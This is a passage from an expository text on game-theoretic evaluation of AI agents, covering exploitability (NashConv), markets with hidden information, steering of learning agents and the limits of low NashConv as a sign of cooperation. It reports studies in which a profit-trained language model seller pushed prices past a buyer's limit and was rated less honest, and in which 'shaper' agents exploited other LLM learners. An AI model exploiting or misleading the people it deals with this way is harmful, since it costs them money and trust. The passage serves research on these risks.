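| Items the seller will sell for 50 | all | those with quality up to 50 |
| Average quality of items sold | 50 | 25 |
| Average value to the buyer | 75 | 37.5 |
| Buyer's average gain per sale | 25 | -12.5 |
| Chance of a sale | 100% | 50% |
| Buyer's average payoff | 25 | -6.25 |

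The buyer's policy hasn't changed. The seller keeps the items worth more to it than the price, but it isn't trying to hurt the buyer. A seller that wanted to hurt the buyer would sell only items of quality below 33.3, which are worth less than 50 to the buyer, and the buyer's average loss would be 8.33.

A lower offer doesn't help, because it attracts only worse items. If the buyer offers $b$, the seller accepts with probability $b/100$, and the items it sells are worth $1.5 \cdot b/2 = 0.75b$ to the buyer on average. The buyer's average payoff is

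$$\frac{b}{100}(0.75b - b) = -\frac{b^2}{400},$$

which is negative for every offer between 0 and 100. Raising the offer further doesn't help either, since the average item is worth only 75 to the buyer. The best offer is 0, and trade collapses. Each side gains nothing, although every item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller and trade could have produced an average gain of 25. NashConv is zero again.

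George Akerlof used the same ratio of 1.5 in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), his paper on how sellers' better knowledge of used cars can destroy a market. In 1985, William Samuelson and Max Bazerman turned the problem into an experiment in which a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. Buyers in this situation often forget that a seller's acceptance suggests lower quality.

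*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the bids that mistake would produce with those in a later experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman. When the company was worth between 1.50 and 6.00 to the seller, the best bid was 3.00, a buyer making the mistake would bid 3.56, and people bid even more. When it was worth between 0.50 and 1.00, the best bid was 1.00, the mistaken bid was 0.81, and people bid even less. They missed that a higher bid would also have brought in better companies.

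Sellers can have the same problem. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) analyses markets in which a seller names a price to a buyer who may know more about the item. If the buyer accepts, the seller learns that the item is probably worth more than the seller had thought.

Sellers of good and bad items would both describe their items as good, so the description alone can't solve the problem. Costly signals can help if they are more expensive for sellers of bad items. A warranty is one example, because a bad item leads to more claims.

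A partner can also combine the two advantages by committing to what the agent will see. Garrido-Merchán gives an example based on a theory by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. A judge convicts a defendant if guilt is at least 50% likely, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who wants convictions commits in advance to a method of investigation. A perfectly accurate method would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor instead chooses a method that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Incriminated defendants are then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all, and the conviction rate rises to 60%.

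The judge decides correctly in 70% of cases, which is no better than acquitting everyone without an investigation. It can't do better with the evidence it receives, and no other method would get the prosecutor more convictions. Both deviation gains are therefore zero, even though only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

### Language models with unequal information

Current language models don't reliably turn better information into better deals. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models negotiate against copies of themselves over everyday goods such as rice and soap. Each side knew its own limit, meaning the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would take. In some negotiations, one side also knew the other's limit. Both sides made offers at the same time for up to six rounds, and once the buyer's offer reached the seller's,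 they traded at the midpoint of the two offers.

When both sides knew both limits, the models split the gains roughly evenly. When only one side knew both, the uninformed side got 58% to 70% of the gains, with every model and in both roles, although theory predicts an advantage for the informed side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that uninformed agents opened with ambitious offers and informed agents gave way to them. The simultaneous offers may have contributed, although preliminary runs with alternating offers gave similar results.

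*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly found that agents that knew their partner's preferences could model them well but didn't use that knowledge to get more for themselves. When only the seller was informed, the buyer's payoff rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell slightly. Erdogan and colleagues report that an informed agent that moves second may still get less than its uninformed partner, because moving first can outweigh knowing more.

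An informed partner can still do harm when it is trained for profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for profit. As a seller that knew the buyer's limit, it moved the price in its own favour by 35% or 47% of the available gains, depending on the training method. In the stronger case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by agreeing. Another model that judged the conversations also rated the seller as less honest after training.

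The rice buyer knew its own limit and could have declined the deal for a payoff of 0. Its loss would therefore show up in its deviation gain, unlike the loss of the buyer who offered 50 in a game modeled with an ignorant seller.

Weaker models make this mistake more often. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer that knew the demand for a product and a seller that didn't. In 19.2% of negotiations, the least capable of the nine models accepted contracts that left one party worse off than no deal. The rate was at most 0.6% for the more capable models. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models.

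Such a check is harder when the agent doesn't know what the item is worth. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tested language models in sealed-bid auctions for an item with the same unknown value to everyone. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, so winning suggests that the bidder overestimated. When the winner paid its own bid, it lost money on average in every version of the auction, a mistake that people make too.

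These experiments show how much the order of moves and the distribution of information can change the outcome for the same model. But none of them used agents known to be near an equilibrium, and they don't measure how large the change is at a given NashConv.

### Calculating NashConv in the right game

For the offer of 50, one can correctly reply that the buyer's designer made a modelling error and that NashConv works well in the game the agents are really playing. Once the model includes the seller's knowledge, the buyer loses 6.25 by offering 50 and nothing by offering 0, so its deviation gain is 6.25. The seller already best-responds, so NashConv is also 6.25.

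The corrected model also shows the error of a buyer that knows the seller is informed but overlooks that the seller is more likely to accept when the value is low. That buyer would offer 37.5 and expect to gain 14.06 on average, but it would actually lose 3.52 on average, so its deviation gain is 3.52.

*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) describes software for takeover auctions in which each bidder has a private estimate of the target's value. The program shows each bidder only its own private information and what is public, because a leak of a rival's estimate "would silently invalidate exploitability". The paper calculates exploitability in a version of the auction with payoffs altered to be zero-sum. For economic questions, such as how much a better-informed bidder gains, it uses the equilibrium of the auction in which each bidder maximises its own profit.

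Often, however, the designer can't know which game the agent will face. The standard approach, which John Harsanyi developed, is to put that uncertainty into the game as a random first move. Suppose a fraction $q$ of sellers know the quality and the buyer can't tell which ones. An offer of 50 then earns the buyer

$$25(1-q) - 6.25q = 25 - 31.25q$$

on average, and it is the best offer as long as $q$ is below 0.8. If half of the sellers are informed, the buyer earns 9.375 on average and NashConv is zero, although it still loses 6.25 on average to the informed ones. If the designer assumed one half but the true fraction is 0.9, the buyer loses 3.125 on average. The calculation is now as reliable as the estimate of $q$, and NashConv provides no check on that estimate.

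Even a perfect model of the game doesn't remove the agent's disadvantage. The responder in the ultimatum game knows which game it is playing, and so does the follower who gets 0.5 in the Up/Down game.

The same is true in two-player zero-sum games. A Rock-Paper-Scissors player that chooses each move with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, yet an opponent that sees each move before replying can win every round. If the model includes that order of moves, NashConv is zero when the opponent always plays the winning reply, and the zero-sum guarantee still applies, but it guarantees the first player a payoff of only -1.

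## Learning agents that can be steered

The agents in the previous sections mostly kept the same policy after meeting a new partner. Many agents keep learning as they interact, and a partner that anticipates how they learn can influence the policy they end up with. If two copies of a learning rule train together and reach a NashConv of zero, that doesn't show which policy the same rule would learn with a different partner.

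In the Up/Down game from the previous section, two learners that each favour whichever action has done best so far settle on Up and Left. This is the game's only equilibrium, where they earn 2 and 1 and NashConv is zero. If a player that chooses Up only 40% of the time replaces the row learner, Right earns the column learner 0.6 on average and Left only 0.4, so the column learner moves to Right. Its payoff falls from 1 to 0.6, while the row player's rises from 2 to 3.4.

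### Regret over time

The usual standard for a learning rule is regret, which compares what a learner earned with what it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round. If the learner plays $a_t$ and its partner plays $b_t$ in round $t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_t, b_t).$$

A learning rule is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the partner does. One such rule is exponential weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely the more it would have earned so far. Hartline bounds its average regret by $2h\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ for $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and $h$. With two actions and payoffs up to 1, the average regret is at most 0.017 after 10,000 rounds.

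If all players repeat the same policies in every round, each player's average regret approaches its deviation gain, and the sum over players approaches NashConv. But no-regret is a property of a learning rule that holds with every partner, while NashConv measures one policy profile. A no-regret learner also earns at least about its security value in the long run, because the best single action earns at least as much against the partner's actual moves as the learner's safest policy would have.

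Regret, like a deviation gain, is calculated as if the partner's moves would have stayed the same had the learner acted differently. Suppose a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that always defects earns 4 once and then 1 in every later round. It has no regret, because cooperating against those same moves would have earned less. But if it had cooperated from the start, the partner would have kept cooperating, and the learner would have earned 3 every round.

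### How far a leader can push a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a leader who knows the game can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no weakly dominated actions. The leader repeats its best commitment policy, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best response.

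The Up/Down game shows why this works. When the leader chooses Up 40% of the time, every round in which the learner chooses Left adds 0.2 to its regret on average. If the learner uses exponential weights, its average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.017, so it chooses Left in at most about 8% of rounds. The leader therefore earns at least 3.23 per round. In a longer game, the leader can choose Up closer to half the time and earn nearly 3.5.

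A leader can exploit some no-regret learners further. A mean-based learner rarely chooses an action whose total past payoff is clearly below that of the best action. Exponential weights and several other popular rules are mean-based. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which a leader can take advantage of this by changing its policy partway through. In the version below, the leader chooses the row, and 0.1 replaces a small number in the original.

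| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0.1 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| **B** | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play B while the learner plays Right, which gives the leader a payoff of 2. But if the leader commits to B more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and the leader gets -2. If the leader commits to B half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 against any column. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

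Suppose the leader instead plays A for 500 rounds and then B for 500. For simplicity, let the learner always choose the action with the best total so far.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Leader earns | Learner earns | Totals for Left, Middle and Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | A | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, -500, 0 |
| 501 to 550 | B | Left | 0 | -50 | 0, -450, 0 |
| 551 to 1,000 | B | Right | 900 | 0 | -450, 0, 0 |

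The leader averages 0.9 per round, although no fixed policy could have earned it more than 0. In each of the last 450 rounds, Middle would have given the learner 1, but the learner avoids it because of the losses it would have taken from playing Middle in the first half. A learner using exponential weights shifts between actions more gradually, but in a long enough game the leader still earns far more than its Stackelberg value.

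The learner's regret is zero. It earned 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more. To detect the mistake, one has to look separately at the rounds in which the learner chose each action. Swap regret does this by allowing a different replacement for each action:

$$\text{SwapRegret}(T) = \max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u_i(f(a_t), b_t) - u_i(a_t, b_t)\right],$$

where $f$ is a rule such as "play Middle whenever you played Right". In the 550 rounds when the learner played Left, no other action would have earned more. In the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 450 more. Its swap regret is therefore 450, or 0.45 per round.

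A learner with vanishing swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action, covering the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record in which Middle gains 1 per round, so it soon moves on to Middle and the leader earns -2. One can build such a learner by running an ordinary no-regret rule for each action and combining the rules' recommendations.

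Deng and colleagues proved that no leader can average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the action in each group must be close to a best response to the leader's average behaviour in that group, because otherwise the learner would have done better by swapping it for another. The leader could have committed to that average behaviour, so it can't have earned much more than its Stackelberg value in any group. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that if a learning rule doesn't keep swap regret low, a leader can earn well above its Stackelberg value in some game.

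Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to impose this limit in constant-sum games and in games where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only swap besides switching to a single action is exchanging the two, and its gain equals the gain from always playing the first action plus the gain from always playing the second.

The limit is on the leader's payoff, so the learner may still do badly. In the Up/Down game, a learner with no swap regret ends up near 0.5 instead of 1. The leader's extra payoff doesn't always come from the learner. In the three-column game, the learner averages 0, which is its security value and what it would get if the leader committed to its best fixed policy. In other games, the extra payoff does come from the learner. Hartline describes an earlier result in which a seller takes the entire gain from trade from a buyer that uses a mean-based rule.

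Having no swap regret also gives agents weaker protection when several learn at once. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketplace owner facing several sellers that use pricing algorithms. Even if each seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time instead of repeating the best fixed one. The paper presents a set of learning rules that together prevent this kind of manipulation, but they have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. It also proves that no fast method can prevent it in general unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

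### What the leader has to know

In these results, the leader knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a leader that doesn't, using two games with the same payoffs for the leader but different payoffs for the learner. For any method the leader might use, some no-regret learner keeps the leader well below its Stackelberg value in at least one of them, however long they play. This is possible because the learner can behave in a way that hides its payoffs and still keep its regret low.

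So a leader that knows only that its partner is a no-regret learner can't always steer it. But this gives designers limited assurance that a particular learner can't be steered, because the proof allows the learner's rule to depend on the leader's method. Zhang and colleagues also showed that steering becomes possible with a little more information. It is enough to know that the learner has two actions and increases its payoff at every step, or that it uses a known type of gradient method with known step sizes. In both cases the leader can experiment until it knows roughly where the learner's best response changes, and then commit to a policy safely on the side of that boundary where the learner responds as the leader wants. They note that most existing no-regret rules behave much like one of these two cases.

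A learner that prevents a leader from getting more than the Stackelberg value can also make that value easier for the leader to reach. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games in which a leader needs exponentially many rounds to find its best commitment against a particular mean-based learner. That learner responds to its whole history, so each new experiment must be longer than the last by a constant factor. In the same games, the leader can find its best commitment efficiently against a learner with no swap regret, because that learner soon responds to the leader's current play.

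A designer can also treat the learning rule itself as a commitment. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, assume that the partner knows the rule and plays the sequence of actions that maximizes its own payoff against it. If the designer knows the probability of each possible set of partner payoffs, they can efficiently compute the no-regret rule that is best for the learner. This rule in effect offers the partner a pattern of play and switches to no-swap-regret learning if the partner departs from that pattern.

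### One language model steering another

Opponent shaping means training an agent to influence how its partner learns. Early methods assumed that the agent knew its partner's learning rule. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests a method that doesn't need this knowledge. The experiments pair copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google.

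The ordinary learner received as input a description of the game and the previous round's moves. After every 20-round episode, it updated its weights with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to increase its own reward. The shaper updated only after each trial of five episodes, and its objective was to maximise its total reward over the trial. Its input also included how often each outcome had occurred in the trial so far. The shaper could therefore learn moves that lowered its reward in one episode if they changed the learner's next update in the shaper's favour. After training, each pair played 100 test games of 20 rounds.

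The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as in the first section. In Chicken, a crash gave each driver -5 instead of 0, and in the Stag Hunt, two hare hunters got 1 each instead of 3. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper got 6 instead of 3 when both cooperated. The table shows average rewards per round over five training runs, or ten for the ordinary pairs in the last three games.

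| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner paired with the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | -0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Changed Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't report NashConv, but it can be estimated for a single round from the payoffs. In Chicken, every pair of ordinary learners settled on an equilibrium in which one driver earned 3 and the other 1, so the average was 2.00. With a shaper, the learner always ended up as the driver that swerves. That outcome is also an equilibrium, so NashConv is close to zero with or without the shaper and can't be used to detect the steering.

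In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners reached mutual defection, where NashConv is zero. When a learner played against the shaper, their rewards imply that the learner cooperated in at least 96% of rounds while the shaper nearly always defected. This is not an equilibrium, and its NashConv is about 1. Calculating NashConv for the final pair would have revealed the problem here, but nobody could have predicted it from the zero for the two ordinary learners.

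A no-regret learner wouldn't have ended up there. Defecting is always the best response in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the leader's Stackelberg value is 1, and with only two actions the leader can't push such a learner further. The PPO learner earned 0.90 less per round than it could have guaranteed itself by defecting. In Matching Pennies it lost almost every round, although playing heads and tails with equal probability would have guaranteed it an average of 0. The danger therefore also exists in zero-sum games, where low NashConv protects an agent that keeps its current policy, but a partner may be able to lead a learning agent away from that policy.

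The last two rows show that steering can help the learner. In the Stag Hunt, nine of the ten ordinary pairs settled on hare, but every pair with a shaper settled on stag. In the changed Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper led the learner to mutual cooperation. In a single round, the learner could still gain 1 by defecting, while the shaper would lose 2 by defecting, so NashConv is about 1. This is almost the same as when the shaper exploited the learner in the original game, but the learner earned 2.86 instead of 0.10.

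During training in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and then reduced it slowly. To check whether the extra information explained the result, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes so far in the episode. Both still averaged 1.00 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to have an advantage, earning 2.60 to its partner's 1.38. But relabeling the partner's actions changed how the partner played at the start, and the better-informed learner then earned 1.00 to the partner's 3.00. Shapers also succeeded against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

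The evidence covers one small model in games with two actions per player, and the agents could exchange only moves, not messages. Larger models might be harder to steer, or better at steering others. The researchers trained a separate shaper for each type of learner and tested it on the partner it had trained with, so the results don't show that one shaper could exploit a learner it hadn't trained with. Because the test came after training ended, it doesn't show whether the exploited learner would eventually have learned to defect.

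### Adapting within an episode

Freezing an agent's weights doesn't necessarily stop it from learning. If its next action depends on everything that has happened so far, it can work out what kind of partner it has and adapt during a single game. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of adaptation can also be exploited, but that it leads to cooperation when both partners adapt.

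The agents were small neural networks trained on Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator got -1. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent. The other half were against simple partners with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it faced. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two training methods.

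Weis and colleagues then tested their explanation in steps, using their own method, PPI, at each step. An agent trained only against the simple partners learned to recognise a partner's strategy and respond well to it within a game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding a partner's cooperation just enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the partner, while keeping the larger share. When two extorters then trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then through updates to their weights, until both mostly cooperated.

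Either of two changes to the original training removed this effect. In the first, the researchers told each agent at the start of a game whether its partner was another learner or a simple partner, and which probabilities a simple partner used. The agents no longer had to infer anything about their partner during the game, and they ended in mutual defection. In the second, agents trained only against another learner and also ended in mutual defection. For PPI, the second test also replaced the pretraining data with random moves, so the missing simple partners may not be the only cause. Single-round NashConv is nevertheless lower for the defecting agents than for the cooperating ones.

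A partner can therefore exploit an agent that adapts, but it can also steer that agent towards cooperation, which is impossible with an agent that always defects. Cooperation was less reliable when Weis and colleagues repeated the steps with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. The two extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection.

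## Why a low value says little about cooperation

Low NashConv doesn't imply cooperation. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection has a NashConv of zero, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The example doesn't show that defecting is unsafe, however. Defecting has the highest guaranteed payoff in the game, and at mutual defection a player's vulnerability is 0 because a change by the partner can only help that player.

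In this game, NashConv and cooperation are exactly linked, but in the wrong direction. Suppose the row player cooperates with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 3, so the row player earns $1 - p + 3q$ and the column player earns $1 - q + 3p$. Social welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs, is therefore $2 + 2(p + q)$. As the first section showed, NashConv is $p + q$, which gives

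$$\text{social welfare} = 2 + 2 \cdot \text{NashConv}.$$

An algorithm that lowers NashConv by 1 in this game also lowers the players' total payoff by 2. A player's deviation gain counts the 1 it gains by defecting but not the 3 its partner loses.

Other games have no such link in either direction.

| Game | Profile | NashConv | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | both hunt stag | 0 | 8 |
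| | both hunt hare | 0 | 6 |
| Chicken | both swerve | 2 | 4 |
| | one swerves, one goes straight | 0 | 4 |
| | both randomise evenly | 0 | 3 |

The best outcome for the group isn't always an equilibrium. It is one in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two kinds of outcome have the highest total payoff, and only one kind is an equilibrium.

A low NashConv doesn't imply high welfare, even when the players' interests are identical. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Both get 100 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. The best outcome is an equilibrium, as it always is in identical-interest games, because a switch that helped one player would help everyone. But NashConv is also zero when both choose B and earn a hundredth as much. In two-player zero-sum games, by contrast, the total payoff is the same in every outcome, so the players have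 nothing to gain by cooperating.

### One hundred rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate because their partners can respond to what they do. For example, a player using tit-for-tat, the policy from the previous section, cooperates first and then copies its partner. Two tit-for-tat players who meet for 100 rounds cooperate throughout and earn 3 each per round.

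Either of them could do slightly better by defecting in round 100, which earns 4 instead of 3 and leaves the partner no time to respond. Defecting from round 99 onward would earn 4 and then 1 in the last two rounds, which is worse than 3 and then 4. The best deviation therefore gains 1 over the whole game, or 0.01 per round, and NashConv per round is 0.02. Two players who always defect have a NashConv of 0 but earn only 1 per round, so a researcher who picks the pair with the lower NashConv gets the pair that earns a third as much.

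A pair that cooperates can't have a NashConv of exactly zero. Suppose such a pair were at an exact equilibrium of the 100-round game, and consider the last round in which either player might cooperate. That player could gain 1 by defecting in that round instead. It could then keep defecting and earn at least 1 in every remaining round, which is all it would have earned anyway. The player would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, so both players must defect in every round at every exact equilibrium.

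The economist Roy Radner drew attention to this gap between exact and approximate equilibrium in 1980. He studied firms that compete over a long but fixed number of periods, and assumed that each firm is satisfied if its average profit is within $\varepsilon$ of the best it could get. However small $\varepsilon$ is, the firms can collude for most of a long enough game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players meet this condition if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.01 in a game of 100 rounds, or at least 0.001 in a game of 1,000 rounds.

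A pair of strategies with a low but positive NashConv may cooperate fully or not at all. If a solver counts as converged when NashConv per round is below 0.05, both pairs pass. At a threshold of 0.01, the tit-for-tat pair fails, even though it cooperates. Whether a pair passes also depends on whether one averages or sums payoffs over rounds. With summed payoffs, the tit-for-tat pair has a NashConv of 2, the same as mutual cooperation in a single round.

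### The same behaviour with different scores

NashConv also depends on how players would respond to moves that nobody makes. The table shows per-round figures for four policies in the 100-round game, each playing against a copy of itself.

| Both players' policy | Payoff to each | NashConv | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defect first, then copy the partner | 1 | 3.96 | 1 |
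| Cooperate first, then copy the partner (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A pair of tit-for-tat players and a pair of unconditional cooperators would both cooperate in all 100 rounds, which is the best joint outcome. But NashConv is a hundred times higher for the unconditional cooperators, because either player could defect in every round and the other would keep cooperating.

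The first two rows also produce identical behaviour, since all four players defect throughout. But a player that defects first and then copies its partner will cooperate with anyone who starts cooperating. A partner that cooperated for 99 rounds and defected in the last would earn 2.98 per round against it instead of 1. Each player's deviation gain is therefore 1.98, and NashConv is 3.96, the highest in the table. This policy guarantees 1 per round, the same as constant defection, and it also reciprocates cooperation. NashConv is high because each player could earn more by starting to cooperate, which the other would reciprocate.

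A purely selfish agent can also get a low score in a cooperative outcome. In a stag hunt, an agent that cares only about its own payoff hunts stag if it expects its partner to do so. We learn little from this about whether it would give up anything for a joint benefit in another game.

### When the players don't know which round is the last

The argument that rules out cooperation in 100 rounds depends on the players knowing which round is last. Suppose instead that after each round there is some fixed chance of another. A tit-for-tat player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 1 now, but earns 0 instead of 3 in the next round if there is one. Neither this nor defecting forever increases the player's expected total if the chance of another round is at least one third, so two tit-for-tat players are then at an exact equilibrium. At a chance of one third, the game lasts only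 1.5 rounds on average, so cooperation can be an exact equilibrium even in a very short game if the players don't know when it will end.

The general result is the folk theorem, which applies when the players see each other's past moves and the chance of continuing is high enough. Under these conditions, any average payoffs that the players can reach through some pattern of play are the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided every player gets more than the lowest payoff its partners can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. With two players, this minimum is the security value. Versions of the theorem that also require credible punishments need a further condition when there are more than two players.

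In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimum is 1 for each player. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium outcome, and so is a pattern in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only every second round, so that the first averages 1.5 and the second 3.5. Departing from either pattern is unprofitable because the other player then defects forever. Constant defection is also an equilibrium. Social welfare ranges from 2 to 6 per round across these equilibria, but NashConv is zero at all of them.

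The condition that players see each other's moves matters in practice. If one of two tit-for-tat players mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, it retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting. Each averages a payoff of 2 per round instead of 3 until another mistake changes the pattern.

### Games where a low value guarantees some welfare

In some games, a low NashConv limits how far the players' total payoff can fall below the best possible total. Computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure how bad equilibria can get. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) defines it as social welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible social welfare. It is 1/3 in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and 3/4 in the Stag Hunt.

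Tim Roughgarden developed a general way of bounding this ratio. Let $W(\pi)$ be social welfare at profile $\pi$, let OPT be the highest social welfare possible, and let $\pi^*$ be a profile that achieves it. As Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, set out the definition, a game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth, with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu > -1$, if every profile $\pi$ satisfies

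$$\sum_i u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) \geq \lambda \, \text{OPT} - \mu W(\pi).$$

Each term on the left is the payoff one player would get by switching alone to its part in the best outcome. The condition requires the sum of these payoffs to be fairly large unless social welfare is already high.

The link to NashConv takes two steps. A best response earns a player at least as much as switching to its part in the best outcome, so

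$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) \geq \sum_i u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) - W(\pi) \geq \lambda \, \text{OPT} - (1 + \mu) W(\pi).$$

Rearranging gives

$$W(\pi) \geq \frac{\lambda \, \text{OPT} - \text{NashConv}(\pi)}{1 + \mu}.$$

At an equilibrium, the players therefore get at least a share $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the best total, and the guarantee weakens gradually as NashConv rises.

Suppose two street vendors each choose between a large square, where customers spend 6, and a small square, where they spend 2. If both choose the same square, they share its customers equally.

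| | Large square | Small square |
|---|---|---|
| **Large square** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Small square** | 2, 6 | 1, 1 |

The best total is 8, with one vendor at each square. The smoothness condition holds in all four cells with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/2$, so social welfare is at least $(8 - \text{NashConv})/1.5$. At an equilibrium, NashConv is zero and this bound is 5.33. The only equilibrium has both vendors at the large square, for a total of 6, so the bound is slightly loose. It still rules out the worst outcome, where both vendors choose the small square and earn 2 in total.

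The same calculation for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma gives almost nothing. The best total is 6. When both players defect, a player who switches to cooperation alone earns 0, so the condition becomes $0 \geq 6\lambda - 2\mu$, and $\lambda$ can be at most $\mu/3$. With $\lambda = \mu/3$ the condition also holds at every other profile, and the bound is

$$W(\pi) \geq \frac{2\mu - \text{NashConv}(\pi)}{1 + \mu}.$$

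At an equilibrium, this guarantees a total of 1 if $\mu = 1$, 1.8 if $\mu = 9$ and 1.98 if $\mu = 99$. As $\mu$ grows, the guarantee approaches 2, a third of the best total, but never reaches it. The players get 2 when both defect, and no profile has a lower total, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Anagnostides and Sandholm warn about cases like this, where the best ratio requires arbitrarily large $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and regard them as a trivial form of smoothness.

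The two games differ in who benefits when one player does its part. A vendor who moves to the small square while the other stays at the large one still earns 2, whereas a player who cooperates with a defector earns 0 and the defector gets the whole benefit. Smoothness therefore tends to fail where people most need a disposition to cooperate.

Useful guarantees do exist for several important classes of games. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) lists auctions in which bidders compete for several items at once and each winner pays the second-highest bid, as well as congestion games in which costs rise linearly with use. For traffic, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias showed in 2005 that if a finite number of drivers choose routes, each driver adds the same amount of traffic, and the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic, then the total delay at an equilibrium is at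 most 2.5 times the minimum possible.

The guarantee also covers agents that are still learning. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015) proves a bound of the same form for average social welfare over many rounds, with the players' average total regret in place of NashConv. The bound can also use a measure of welfare other than the sum of the players' payoffs, such as one that includes the effects on bystanders. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) states a version of the condition for this purpose:

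$$\sum_i u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) - \sum_i u_i(\pi) + W(\pi) \geq \lambda W(\pi^*) - \mu W(\pi).$$

The first two terms together are at most NashConv, so the same bound follows.

Two-player constant-sum games satisfy the original condition with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, so their equilibria achieve 100% of the best total. This guarantee is uninformative because every outcome in these games has the same total.

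Anagnostides and Sandholm also found that good welfare guarantees can make equilibria easier to reach. High welfare at equilibrium doesn't in general make an equilibrium easy to compute, but if smoothness with bounded $\lambda$ and $\mu$ guarantees fully optimal welfare, certain no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium. They extended this result to games with many players, provided the guaranteed share of optimal welfare approaches 100% quickly enough as the number of players grows. In some of these cases, a small fraction of players may still have a lot to gain by deviating.

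### How much welfare a given exploitability allows

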